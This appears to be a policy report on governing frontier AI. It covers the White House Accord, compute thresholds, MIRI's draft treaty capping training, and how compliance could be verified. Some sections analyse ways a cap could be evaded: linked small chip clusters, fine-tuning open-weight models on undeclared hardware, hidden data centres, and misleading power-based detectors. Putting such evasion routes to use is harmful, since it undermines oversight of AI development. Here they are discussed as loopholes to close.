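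A law could impose a fine that makes restraint more profitable. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be good, even though the group's larger plan puts an international agreement first. American companies would then need less trust in one another, but the law would not cover China. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want any intervention to avoid putting the more cautious labs and countries at a disadvantage. Voluntary delays create that disadvantage.

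### The White House Accord

The pact that the six companies signed on 29 September is called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long. The signatories are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and the document describes four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models during training and use, especially for dangerous skills in hacking, biology and chemistry.
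- An internal team checks that the monitoring works and fixes problems.
- An outside auditor tests the same controls independently.
- A committee of the company's board reviews the audits and enforces repairs.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", and it has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States, examines the Accord's wording. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers. A government lawyer would strike both words from a CFIUS agreement because nobody could prove a breach. The companies use "will" only once, when they promise to meet regularly. The former official's larger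 complaint is that the Accord leaves the commercial incentive to keep testing frontier capabilities untouched, so the payoffs in the game stay the same.

The audits could still help by making companies more confident in one another, but only if rivals can see the results. PYMNTS noted that the Accord doesn't require anyone to publish them.

The agreement did become more concrete on 3 December, when the signatories met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" for the board committees to meet by the January date too, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Outsiders can at least check whether a company has hired an auditor on time. The task force's report on AI's risks and opportunities is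 due at the start of February, 120 days after Trump announced the group on 4 October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

### When the government is the owner

A company obeys its regulator because the regulator can fine it, withdraw a licence or send someone to prison. If the government runs the AI project itself, the regulator loses much of this power. A fine only moves money from one public account to another, and the head of the project may outrank the head of the agency inspecting it.

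A government can acquire a stake in the AI it regulates through early access to models as well as through ownership. In a letter to Trump that the advocacy group ARI (2026) published in September, a coalition objected to a confidential review process that would give the federal government priority access to frontier models. An agency that wants a model early, for intelligence work or cyberdefence, has a reason not to tell the developer to take another three months. Trump has also shown interest in the government buying shares in major AI companies, according to Puresource News. A government that owned shares would lose money whenever its regulator delayed a profitable release.

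Secrecy adds to the problem, because a government can classify its project and keep out journalists, most courts and outside auditors. Foreign governments can't see in either, so they have less reason to believe a promise of restraint. In the game, a secret state project lowers the other side's $q$, possibly far enough to set off a race that neither side wanted.

State ownership also has advantages. A public project has no shareholders to satisfy and could stop without going bankrupt. A single national project would end the race between domestic companies, though not the one between countries. Governments also know things that companies don't. OpenAI's blueprint mentions classified intelligence and expertise in defending against biological, chemical and nuclear weapons.

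When one body both promotes and regulates a technology, the usual remedy is to separate the two roles. The US Atomic Energy Commission promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress voted in 1974 to break it up and give regulation to a new agency. A similar split for AI would need an inspection agency with security clearance, its own budget and a chief whom the project's director can't dismiss. Both bodies would still answer to the same president or ruling party, but joint ownership by several countries would bring in people who answer to other governments.

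### Concentrated power

Even careful owners of open-ended AI might end up with too much power. A patent expires and a single invention eventually becomes ordinary, but an open-ended system would keep producing new discoveries, designs and strategies for its owner. If only a few owners can afford such a system, they could keep renewing their advantage.

Marciniak describes how market power turns into what he calls private governance, in which a company's contracts and technical choices work like public rules. He considers the danger greatest when people need a service, can't easily replace the provider, can't see how it makes decisions and have no effective way to challenge those decisions. A frontier developer could meet all four conditions without breaking any law.

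Regulation can make this worse. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned that companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that create a "moat" around their business. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* makes the same charge against pacing, arguing that only rich, established companies can afford to comply. Some bills try to avoid this by applying only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, but according to Lawfare, startups dispute that such exemptions spare them the burden.

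The cartel argument is weaker than it sounds when applied to frontier AI. A newcomer that can spend several hundred million dollars on a training run can also afford an audit. Limiting how fast the leaders advance would also give followers time to catch up, provided the limit didn't bind them too. The argument is much stronger against rules that reach small developers, or against a permanent licence that existing companies get automatically but newcomers struggle to obtain.

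Rulers are a danger too, and a government may find it convenient to have a few companies that depend on it. According to saanyaojha's *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, Amodei has proposed limits on domestic autonomous weapons, stronger privacy protections and a right for citizens to use AI when dealing with the state.

**Independent audit** is the remedy companies accept most readily, but auditors may have ties to the companies they audit. The American Conservative alleges that METR, an evaluation group that says it takes no money from AI companies, has personal and funding ties to Anthropic's circle. It also reports that Anthropic will pay another evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. If that figure is right, Accenture could lose a lot of money by displeasing Anthropic. Paying auditors from a public fund that companies contribute to could fix this financial conflict, but someone would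 still need the power to act on a bad report.

Another reply is to divide authority among agencies, courts, the legislature and the American states, so that no single office controls the technology. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video startup, complained that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who would hold power over it. Dividing their power answers part of that complaint. But it also slows decisions, and Amodei already considers political institutions slow. *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares them to Tolkien's Treebeard, a tree-like creature who takes a whole day to say hello.

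**Public access** to computing power would let universities test companies' claims and pursue research that companies neglect. Marciniak sees public research capacity as necessary alongside competition law. Many universities now rely on cloud credits from the companies they should scrutinise, which may steer their research. Public clusters would help, though few governments could afford to match a frontier developer. Being able to study a model also gives researchers no say in what its owner builds next.

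**Open-weight models** spread power most directly, because their developers can't choose who runs them. In July, Nvidia led a public letter supporting them. Anthropic did not sign, and Amodei replied with warnings about cyberattacks, biological attacks and authoritarian governments, though the company says it has never advocated a ban. But published weights help rich users more than poor ones, because poor users can afford to run only a few copies. A country that relies on open weights to keep its AI companies in check also can't recall a published model that turns out to be dangerous.

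## What a worldwide limit on frontier training would prohibit

Several laws already use training compute to identify frontier models. They impose extra duties on developers whose training runs cross a compute threshold, but they don't forbid those runs.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine offenders since August 2026. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers who train models with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP to report critical safety incidents. Those with more than \$500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan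 for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The largest known training run used $5\times10^{26}$ FLOP, which is fifty times the European threshold and five times the American ones, but none of these laws would have stopped it.

The US has no federal compute threshold. President Biden introduced one by executive order in October 2023, which *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes as the first anywhere, but President Trump revoked it when he returned to office. The law review article recommends using a threshold only as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny. Developers can estimate compute before they start training, and regulators can check it afterwards, but compute is a rough guide to danger. For example, early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until compute reached about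 $2\times10^{22}$ FLOP, when scores jumped.

There is also no agreed way to count training compute. Published estimates usually cover only the final pretraining run, whereas the EU adds fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. If a developer spends $8\times10^{24}$ FLOP on pretraining and $3\times10^{24}$ on fine-tuning and synthetic data, the model is over the EU's threshold by the EU's count but under it by the usual one. When a threshold only triggers duties, the counting method affects what paperwork and testing the developer must do, but under a compute cap it would determine whether the run was legal.

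### The fullest draft of a ban

The most detailed proposal for a cap comes from MIRI's Technical Governance Team. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles, with a commentary on each. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until researchers know how to make it safe, which could take decades.

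The ban has to be worldwide because a smaller one wouldn't last. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the US and China paused, the next country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

Nobody can test in advance whether a training run will produce a superintelligence. The draft therefore treats any unauthorised AI development beyond its limits as an attempt to build one, so inspectors would need to prove the size of a run but not the developer's intentions.

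The limits on training are:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to $10^{22}$ FLOP | No approval needed |
| New model, $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| New model, above $10^{24}$ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above $10^{23}$ FLOP | Banned |

To train a model in the monitored range, a developer would hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the compute needed. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list, and the authorities could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

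The lower limit for further training deals with models that already exist. As of mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than $10^{24}$ FLOP, and many of their weights were public. Governments can't recall those weights, so the draft lets people keep using the models but bans large changes to them. The draft also allows exceptions for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety testing, some of which could exceed the main cap.

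Any cluster of chips with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. Countries would have 120 days to find and register all such clusters, and would then update the register at least every 90 days. Owners would keep their chips, but those with small clusters might have to move them to a monitored site and use them remotely. Large data centres could stay where they are. Factories could go on making AI chips under supervision, although the agreement's governing council could limit how many they made each year. Countries outside the agreement would normally get none of these chips.

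**Research.** The draft restricts work on more efficient training methods for general-purpose AI, on better AI chips and on distributed training that could escape monitoring. Officials would divide this research into controlled work, which scientists could do under supervision, and banned work, which nobody could fund, teach or publish. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted.

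**Control of the agreement.** The US and China would form the initial Executive Council, which could act only by consensus. A technical body would run the system day to day, but either country could veto its decisions. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but can't easily sign a treaty alongside China. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan declare itself bound by the rules, as it has done with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

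The agreement has no end date. A country could leave after twelve months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. Governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a years-long record of success and there was a cautious, internationally monitored project to do the work.

### What $10^{24}$ FLOP amounts to

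At the useful speed assumed in the earlier cost illustration, $4\times10^{14}$ FLOP per second for each chip, a run at the cap takes

$$\frac{10^{24}}{4\times10^{14}\times3600}\approx694{,}000\ \text{chip-hours}$$

The table gives the time for clusters of different sizes to reach each of the draft's limits:

| Chips | $10^{22}$ FLOP | $10^{23}$ FLOP | $10^{24}$ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years |
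| 100 | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days |

A cluster of 1,000 chips is small compared with those used to train frontier models, so the cap would restrict far more organisations than the ten or so companies that can afford such training today.

The largest known run is 500 times over the cap. GPT-4, at about $2\times10^{25}$ FLOP, was twenty times over it, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, at $3\times10^{24}$, was three times over. Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained on about 2 trillion tokens in 2023, would have come in just below:

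$$6\times(70\times10^{9})\times(2\times10^{12})=8.4\times10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Developers could therefore still train a new general model with about as much compute as went into a good open-weight model in 2023. Newer methods and data would make it considerably better than Llama 2. Scher and colleagues chose a cap below the 2025 frontier partly to leave room for this kind of progress.

Covenant-72B, the model that volunteers trained over the internet, used a little under half the permitted compute. It would still have needed approval from the two inspectors, who probably could not have given it because they have to be present at the training site and that run had no single site.

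Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach the cap, rather than the five years in the table. They assume that the chips use 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes at nearly $2\times10^{15}$ operations per second, and do useful work half the time. That makes each chip about 2.5 times as fast as in the table. Their assumptions are better for setting a limit, because someone breaking the rules would use the fastest method that worked.

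The cluster limit is meant to make illegal training impractically slow on unmonitored machines while leaving ordinary people alone. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would own that many. A lower limit would also be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think that authorities could easily find clusters of 10,000 chips but might struggle to find those with fewer than 100. They expect registering every cluster above 16 chips to take two years, which conflicts with the 120 days in their treaty text.

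The 16-chip limit protects the main training cap as intended, since few people would run 16 expensive chips for two years to train a model that would be out of date when it was finished. It gives much less protection against illegal changes to existing models. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, someone who downloaded a powerful open-weight model could exceed the $10^{23}$ limit for further training after 73 days, using 16 chips that nobody has to declare.

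Several small clusters could also work together. The draft counts chips as one cluster if they are networked to share a task, even if far apart, so ten linked groups of 16 chips would be illegal. But each group would look legal to an inspector who didn't know about the others.

### Getting there in stages

Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to adopt all this at once. They sketch a possible route, which they call a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation:

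1. The US and China jointly promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. Both start tracking AI chips.
2. They set up secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems and warn each other before very large training runs.
3. They negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them together.
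4. The full agreement takes effect, and other countries join.

After that, the world would use the time to work on alignment, unemployment, misuse and concentrated power. The last stage is building superintelligence safely, so the plan is a long delay rather than a permanent ban. MIRI's *Summary* acknowledges that states lack the political will, but argues that a crisis, public pressure or better understanding among policymakers could change that suddenly.

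The gradual route conflicts with the reason for having a cap. Scher and colleagues argue that governments must stop before anyone trains a dangerous model, but the first two stages don't limit training. If the compute used in the largest runs keeps growing fivefold a year, those runs will use 125 times as much compute as today's after three years of confidence-building.

### Other ways to draw the line

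Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a shorter treaty before the MIRI draft, with the same cap of $10^{24}$ FLOP and regulation starting at $10^{21}$. It covers military as well as civilian projects. It forbids countries to develop, possess or use any system above the cap, so, read literally, it would outlaw running GPT-4, whereas the MIRI draft would let people go on using models of that size. The Miotti and Wasil treaty does not restrict research, and it leaves the creation of an enforcement agency to later negotiations. It would take effect 60 days after a second country ratified it, which makes it easy to start, but it could begin with neither the US nor China taking part.

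Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who campaigns against building human-level general AI, would set the limit much higher. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, proposes a cap of $10^{27}$ FLOP on the total computation behind a model's output. That is twice the computation used in the largest known training run. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 would reach the cap in under three weeks if it could devote all its chips to one task, so the cap would soon begin to restrict training.

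Aguirre also wants to limit every AI system's running speed to $10^{20}$ FLOP per second, about the combined speed of 250,000 chips at the useful rate assumed above. With only a training cap, a company could run a permitted model on every chip it owned, perhaps to search for a better successor. The speed limit would restrict this use as well. He concedes that both limits would have to be tightened if algorithms improved, and that faster chips would bring ever smaller clusters under the rules.

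In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) focus on mechanisms for a temporary halt. Their "Compute Pause Button" combines limits built into chips, records of who owns the chips, and legal controls on making and exporting them. They explain how to revise a compute threshold but don't commit to a specific one. An expert panel would track scores on a broad set of tests and lower the threshold when a model reached a given score with less compute than before. If a new model needed only a third as much, for example, a cap of $10^{24}$ FLOP might fall to about $3\times10^{23}$. They recommend a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

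Belfield's non-proliferation plan would allow frontier training, but only by licensed developers. At first, developers would have to notify their government before a frontier run. Later they would have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually they would need permission. An international agency would check that countries enforced such rules, and countries without a certified system couldn't import advanced chips.

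Belfield's threshold would rise over time to cover only a few frontier systems, because he is concerned with the most capable models of their day. MIRI wants to keep everyone below a fixed level of ability, so its cap would have to fall as methods improve. Belfield considers a training run of $2\times10^{29}$ FLOP possible by 2030. Under his plan, a careful developer might get permission for such a run, even though it would use 200,000 times the compute MIRI's cap allows.

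Martin and Kelly's *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) similarly proposes constraints that outsiders can verify and audit, covering how companies develop and deploy frontier AI.

| Design | What it would forbid | What could continue |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | New training above $10^{24}$ FLOP, large changes to existing models, some research | Use of existing models; smaller runs, with approval above $10^{22}$ |
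| Miotti and Wasil | Developing, possessing or using systems above $10^{24}$ FLOP | Smaller systems, regulated above $10^{21}$ |
| Keep the Future Human | More than $10^{27}$ FLOP in total, or $10^{20}$ per second | Every training run known so far |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Training above a threshold that experts revise | Training below it |
| Belfield | Frontier training without a government's approval | Approved frontier training of any size |

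A licensing system requires much less of governments than a cap does, because the leading companies can keep working. But the regulator has to judge whether a proposed run is safe, and Scher and colleagues argue that no company, government agency or standards body can do this yet. If they are right, a regulator who licensed a run to train a model above some level of ability would be guessing that it was safe. But regulators may be able to learn to judge safety by supervising a series of runs, each slightly larger than the last, and a cap would prevent that.

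### What would be lost

A cap of $10^{24}$ FLOP would stop the next generation of general models and any benefits they would have brought to medicine, science and the economy. Scher and colleagues accept this, as well as losses to industry and investors and the end of America's lead in AI. They argue that people could keep using today's models and that narrow systems could still improve.

The exceptions would protect a program that reads medical scans, but they would do less for benefits that come from general ability. A model that can help a chemist plan experiments gets much of that skill from the kind of large training run that the cap would forbid.

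Scher and colleagues argue that the danger is large enough to justify the loss. In a 2023 survey that they cite, 38% of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. No government would accept that risk from a nuclear power station. But the case for a halt also depends on how much it would reduce the danger. If the chance of catastrophe is 10% and an imperfectly kept agreement would lower it to 7%, the benefit is three percentage points. That reduction could still justify a very large loss when extinction is at stake, but the quality of enforcement matters as much as the original estimate of the risk.

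Some people who accept that the danger is real would prefer to pause later, when models are closer to being dangerous. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can predict which training run will produce a dangerous model. Once one exists, governments would also have to control who runs it and for what, which is much more intrusive than controlling training.

### Keeping the limit low enough

If the compute needed for a dangerous model falls by a factor of $r$ each year, the largest safe unmonitored cluster shrinks at the same rate. Starting from 16 chips, it reaches a single H100 after

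$$t=\frac{\ln 16}{\ln r}$$

years. That gives 2.5 years if $r$ is 3 and 1.2 years if $r$ is 10. Governments would then need to monitor individual chips and, before long, powerful home computers. Scher and colleagues think that this might be impossible and would certainly be wrong.

The proposal would restrict research to slow the decline in the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. The technical body would also test models from the monitored range to see how much ability a given amount of compute now produces. If it found a sudden improvement, its director could lower a threshold at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it.

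The Council needs consensus, so the US and China would each have a veto. MIRI and the drafters chose consensus to stop governments from weakening the agreement under short-term pressure. But consensus would also let either country block a necessary cut to the cap, perhaps because its own companies had already invested in the permitted range. A better rule might lower the cap automatically on a fixed schedule and require consensus to keep it unchanged.

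### Freedom of research

Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but give three reasons for making an exception. Steady improvements would gradually weaken the cap. A single discovery could also make it ineffective with little warning. The transformer, for example, cut the compute needed by an estimated factor of seven, or about two years of ordinary progress. An entirely different approach to AI might need few chips, which would make monitoring data centres pointless.

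They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work, and they believe the rules could be narrow. Their main precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even in a private laboratory. American courts have never settled whether that is constitutional.

Banned research is also harder to separate from permitted research in AI than in bomb design. A technique that lets a medical model learn from less data may well work for a general one, so the same paper could count as permitted applied research or as a banned efficiency gain. Officials would have to decide case by case, and a cautious university would avoid the subject. The research limits are therefore likely to restrict more work than intended, but without them the cap would probably have to be lowered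 constantly.

Monitoring chips and researchers would also give governments powers that they could abuse. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology. Only people who expect superintelligence soon will find this persuasive. Anyone else would be accepting the definite drawbacks of new surveillance to avoid a speculative concentration of power.

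### Systems that improve after training

A limit on training compute suits a model that learns once and then stays the same, but it only partly suits open-ended systems. The MIRI draft defines training as any process that adjusts a model's weights, including repeated self-play and learning by trial and error. A system that kept updating its weights would eventually reach the limit and have to stop updating them.

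The Darwin Gödel Machine improved without changing any weights. The draft's training limits would not prevent this, and the draft's definition of frontier methods excludes techniques that don't alter the weights, such as prompting. Officials could look for such gains when testing models, but their main response would be to lower the thresholds for new training, which would not affect models already in use.

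Scher and colleagues acknowledged this gap, but wrote that, as of August 2025, existing models didn't obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence just by running. That assumption looks weaker now that Anthropic waits 14 days before using new frontier models for capability research, since the wait would be pointless if such use made no difference.

Aguirre's speed limit applies to running systems, but at his proposed level it would restrict only the very largest. The search on 1,000 chips priced earlier at $17.5 million a year performs about $4\times10^{17}$ FLOP per second, which is 1/250 of the limit and too slow even to trigger his reporting rule for speed. A limit low enough to restrict that search would also restrict many ordinary businesses running chatbots. Aguirre also suggests forbidding systems that evolve, replicate or improve themselves without human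 control. This rule would address open-ended AI directly, but inspectors would have to examine what a program does, which they can't learn by counting operations.

### The diplomatic position in December 2026

The US and China have agreed to talk about AI but not to limit training. Their most specific earlier agreement, in 2024, was about keeping AI from controlling nuclear weapons. After President Trump and President Xi met in September 2026, the US announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios, with another exchange due by November. Beijing's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The incident channel resembles the secure communications in the second stage of MIRI's route, but the two countries still haven't made the promises or set up the chip tracking in the first stage.

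Trump has spoken against a slowdown, saying in September that the US was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to the Associated Press. A year earlier, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told the United Nations that the US rejected centralised international control of AI. China has been warmer towards international bodies and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. But supporting a new organisation does not mean accepting a cap, and Chinese state media were hostile to Amodei's call for slower progress.

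The UN General Assembly voted in August 2025 to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance. These can inform governments but can't impose limits on them. Altman and Amodei briefed the Security Council in September 2026. The Council can pass resolutions that bind every member state, but the US and China can each veto them, so a limit adopted there would need both governments' consent, as the MIRI draft would.

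## How compliance would be checked and enforced

If the US and China agreed to a limit, each would want proof that the other was keeping it. Inspectors would have to find out where the AI chips are, what they are being used for, and whether any chips or projects are undeclared. They could start counting chips almost immediately. Most ways of checking what the chips compute still need years of research, and small hidden sites may be impossible to find reliably.

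### Where the chips are

Counting starts at the factory. So few factories make advanced AI chips that a treaty body could post staff at each one, record every chip's serial number and follow it through testing and packaging to a declared site. Owners would report later sales, moves and disposals, and the records should then balance:

$$\text{made}=\text{installed}+\text{in transit or storage}+\text{destroyed}+\text{missing}$$

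A register like this records who owns the chips and where they are, but not what they are used for. It is much harder to set up for chips that companies have already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite Epoch AI data that link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace many of the others, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Most of those probably belong to ordinary businesses, but a million chips would fill more than 60,000 clusters of 16, the largest size that MIRI's draft treaty leaves unregistered.

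Inspectors can test the register by visiting declared sites and checking a random sample of chips. If 3% of a site's registered chips are missing and inspectors look for 100 serial numbers chosen at random, the probability that they find at least one missing chip is $1-0.97^{100}$, or about 95%. They can then install cameras to check that the chips stay where they are. Scher and Thiergart (2024) say in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that such inspections could begin immediately if governments allowed them. Inspectors would see the hardware but not need to see any code or weights.

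A chip can also help to prove its own location:

1. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back.
3. The server measures the time $t$ between sending the number and getting the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip must be within a distance of $ct/2$, where $c$ is the speed of light.

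A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. If the server is in Singapore, the chip cannot be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 kilometres away. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer, so they can cause false alarms but cannot make a distant chip pass the check. The check gives only a rough location, and it proves nothing if somebody has extracted the key.

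*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and cost less than $1 million over several years. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a Heritage Foundation commentary, mentions demonstrations on Nvidia's H100 chips.

The Chip Security Act, which Congress may soon pass, would require chipmakers to monitor where advanced chips are and tell the government if they suspect that prohibited users have them, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Companies could track the chips through inspections, written statements or signals from the chips themselves. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor,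 says Nvidia's staff privately told him that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this, but at the end of November it said it would require some cloud providers outside the US to use its location technology, which supports Foster's account.

Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that on 3 December the last congressional leader whose approval was needed agreed to put the Chip Security Act into the annual defence bill. Congress still has to pass that bill. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), the head of an advocacy group put the chance of at least a couple of the pending chip measures passing at up to 65%. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns in *Congress'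 Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* that built-in location checks could make the systems that use the chips less secure.

This law would help the US catch smugglers, but it would do little to check compliance with a treaty. The Chinese government has no reason to trust a tracker that an American company designed and operates, and Huawei's chips wouldn't have it. A treaty would need a tracker whose design both governments had examined.

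### What the chips are doing

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the think tank RAND by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), contains the most developed plan for checking how chips are used. Operators would declare what each large cluster had done. Verifiers would check that the declarations were true, that the declared work was legal, and that it accounted for nearly all of the chips' time.

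Even when verifiers account for "nearly all" of a site's chip time, the remainder can be enough to exceed the MIRI cap. If a site has a million chips and verifiers account for 99% of their time, the remaining 1% is 7.2 million chip-hours a month. At the useful speed assumed in the earlier cost illustration, that is about $10^{25}$ FLOP, ten times the cap.

Baker and colleagues designed their system for workloads that occupy thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand chips would perform about $4\times10^{24}$ FLOP in two months, so even the smallest workloads they have in mind are well above the cap. Their methods are much better suited to a limit near today's frontier.

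Verifiers could check a declared training run by repeating parts of it. The developer would save the model's weights at regular intervals and keep the code and data used in between. Verifiers would choose some intervals at random, load the weights saved at the start of each onto a separate cluster, redo the training and compare the result with the weights saved at the end. The weights won't match exactly, because small numerical differences build up in large computations, so both sides would have to agree on a tolerance. Researchers are still working on tests for fabricated records.

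This requires a cluster that both sides trust. In Baker and colleagues' design, the verifier would supply and run the machines inside, while the inspected country would guard the outside and let out only a short result, such as "pass" or "fail". This would keep the developer's weights and data secret, but somebody still has to build the cluster and persuade two rivals to rely on it.

Verifiers can get evidence of whether chips are being used for AI training without seeing any code. Training usually makes chips exchange large amounts of data at regular intervals, while a chatbot service sends mostly text. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from measurements such as power use and network traffic, but the tests did not include operators trying to mislead the software.

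An agreement could restrict what a cluster can do, so that verifiers don't have to guess what it is doing. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The outside connection could carry text to and from users, but not the updates that ordinary distributed training needs. Verifiers would need to inspect the cables but not the code. This option is becoming less effective as researchers find ways to train with less communication.

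Two other kinds of device could check declarations from outside the chips. Network taps would record a random sample of the data passing between chips, which verifiers could compare with the declared work. Because the taps would capture some very sensitive information, both sides would have to vet them and restrict what they sent out. The most thorough taps would also require manufacturers to redesign hardware next to the chips. Power meters and similar sensors reveal much less. If a site used more electricity than its declared work should need, inspectors would have a reason to ask questions. For precise results, a country might need millions of sensors, one for every chip. One per rack would be cheaper but less accurate.

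Security features inside the chips could provide the clearest evidence of compliance by producing signed records of the code and data used to make a model. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, not for inspectors who distrust the chip's owner. Advanced chips also have a poor security record. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for protecting computations. If inspectors couldn't trust existing chips, replacing four million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

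Checks that look only for training would miss an open-ended search that uses a finished model. Ansari finds almost no research on how to govern inference. The trusted cluster that Baker and colleagues describe could in principle examine the code behind a search, but governments would first need a rule defining which searches are forbidden.

### What nobody declared

None of these checks apply to a cluster that inspectors don't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten describe what a data centre looks like from outside at three sizes:

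| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for such a small building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning; everything fits in a 12-metre container |

Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program that searched satellite images for data centres. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. They therefore conclude that inspectors could find most sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody was trying to hide them. They can't rule out that sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents would go undetected if someone deliberately concealed them. They note that the 10,000 figure depends on a single public study and that intelligence agencies may do better.

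This makes a cap as low as MIRI's harder to enforce. At the useful speed assumed earlier, a site with 5,000 chips, half the size at which detection becomes reliable, would reach $10^{24}$ FLOP in six days.

Electricity records don't solve the problem, because millions of businesses use about as much power as 100 AI chips. If a screening method wrongly flagged 1% of a million customers, inspectors would have to visit 10,000 innocent sites. Ansari found no published study of how often power-based methods raise false alarms.

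People may be a better source of evidence about violations than buildings. Under a formal whistleblower programme, employees could privately read their employer's declarations, meet inspectors regularly and collect a reward for reporting a violation. Interviewees might also expose a lie by accident if they give different accounts of the same project. To protect trade secrets, inspectors would have to stick to agreed subjects. The 2025 edition of *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates the use of human sources as highly feasible within a year. In May 2026, the US Senate unanimously passed a whistleblower bill against chip smuggling (Fang, 2026, *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling*).

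OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4. If each of them had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. With a team of 20, it would be only 18%. Baker and colleagues expect automation to reduce the number of people a project needs, so relying on whistleblowers may become less effective as AI improves, although builders, electricians and managers would still know something about the project.

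### Why repeated inspections may not help

Inspectors who miss a hidden site once may find it later. If each round of inspections independently finds it with probability $q$, the chance of finding it within $n$ rounds is

$$P_n=1-(1-q)^n$$

With $q=0.2$, the probability of finding the site within ten rounds is $1-0.8^{10}$, or 89%. At four rounds a year, ten rounds take two and a half years.

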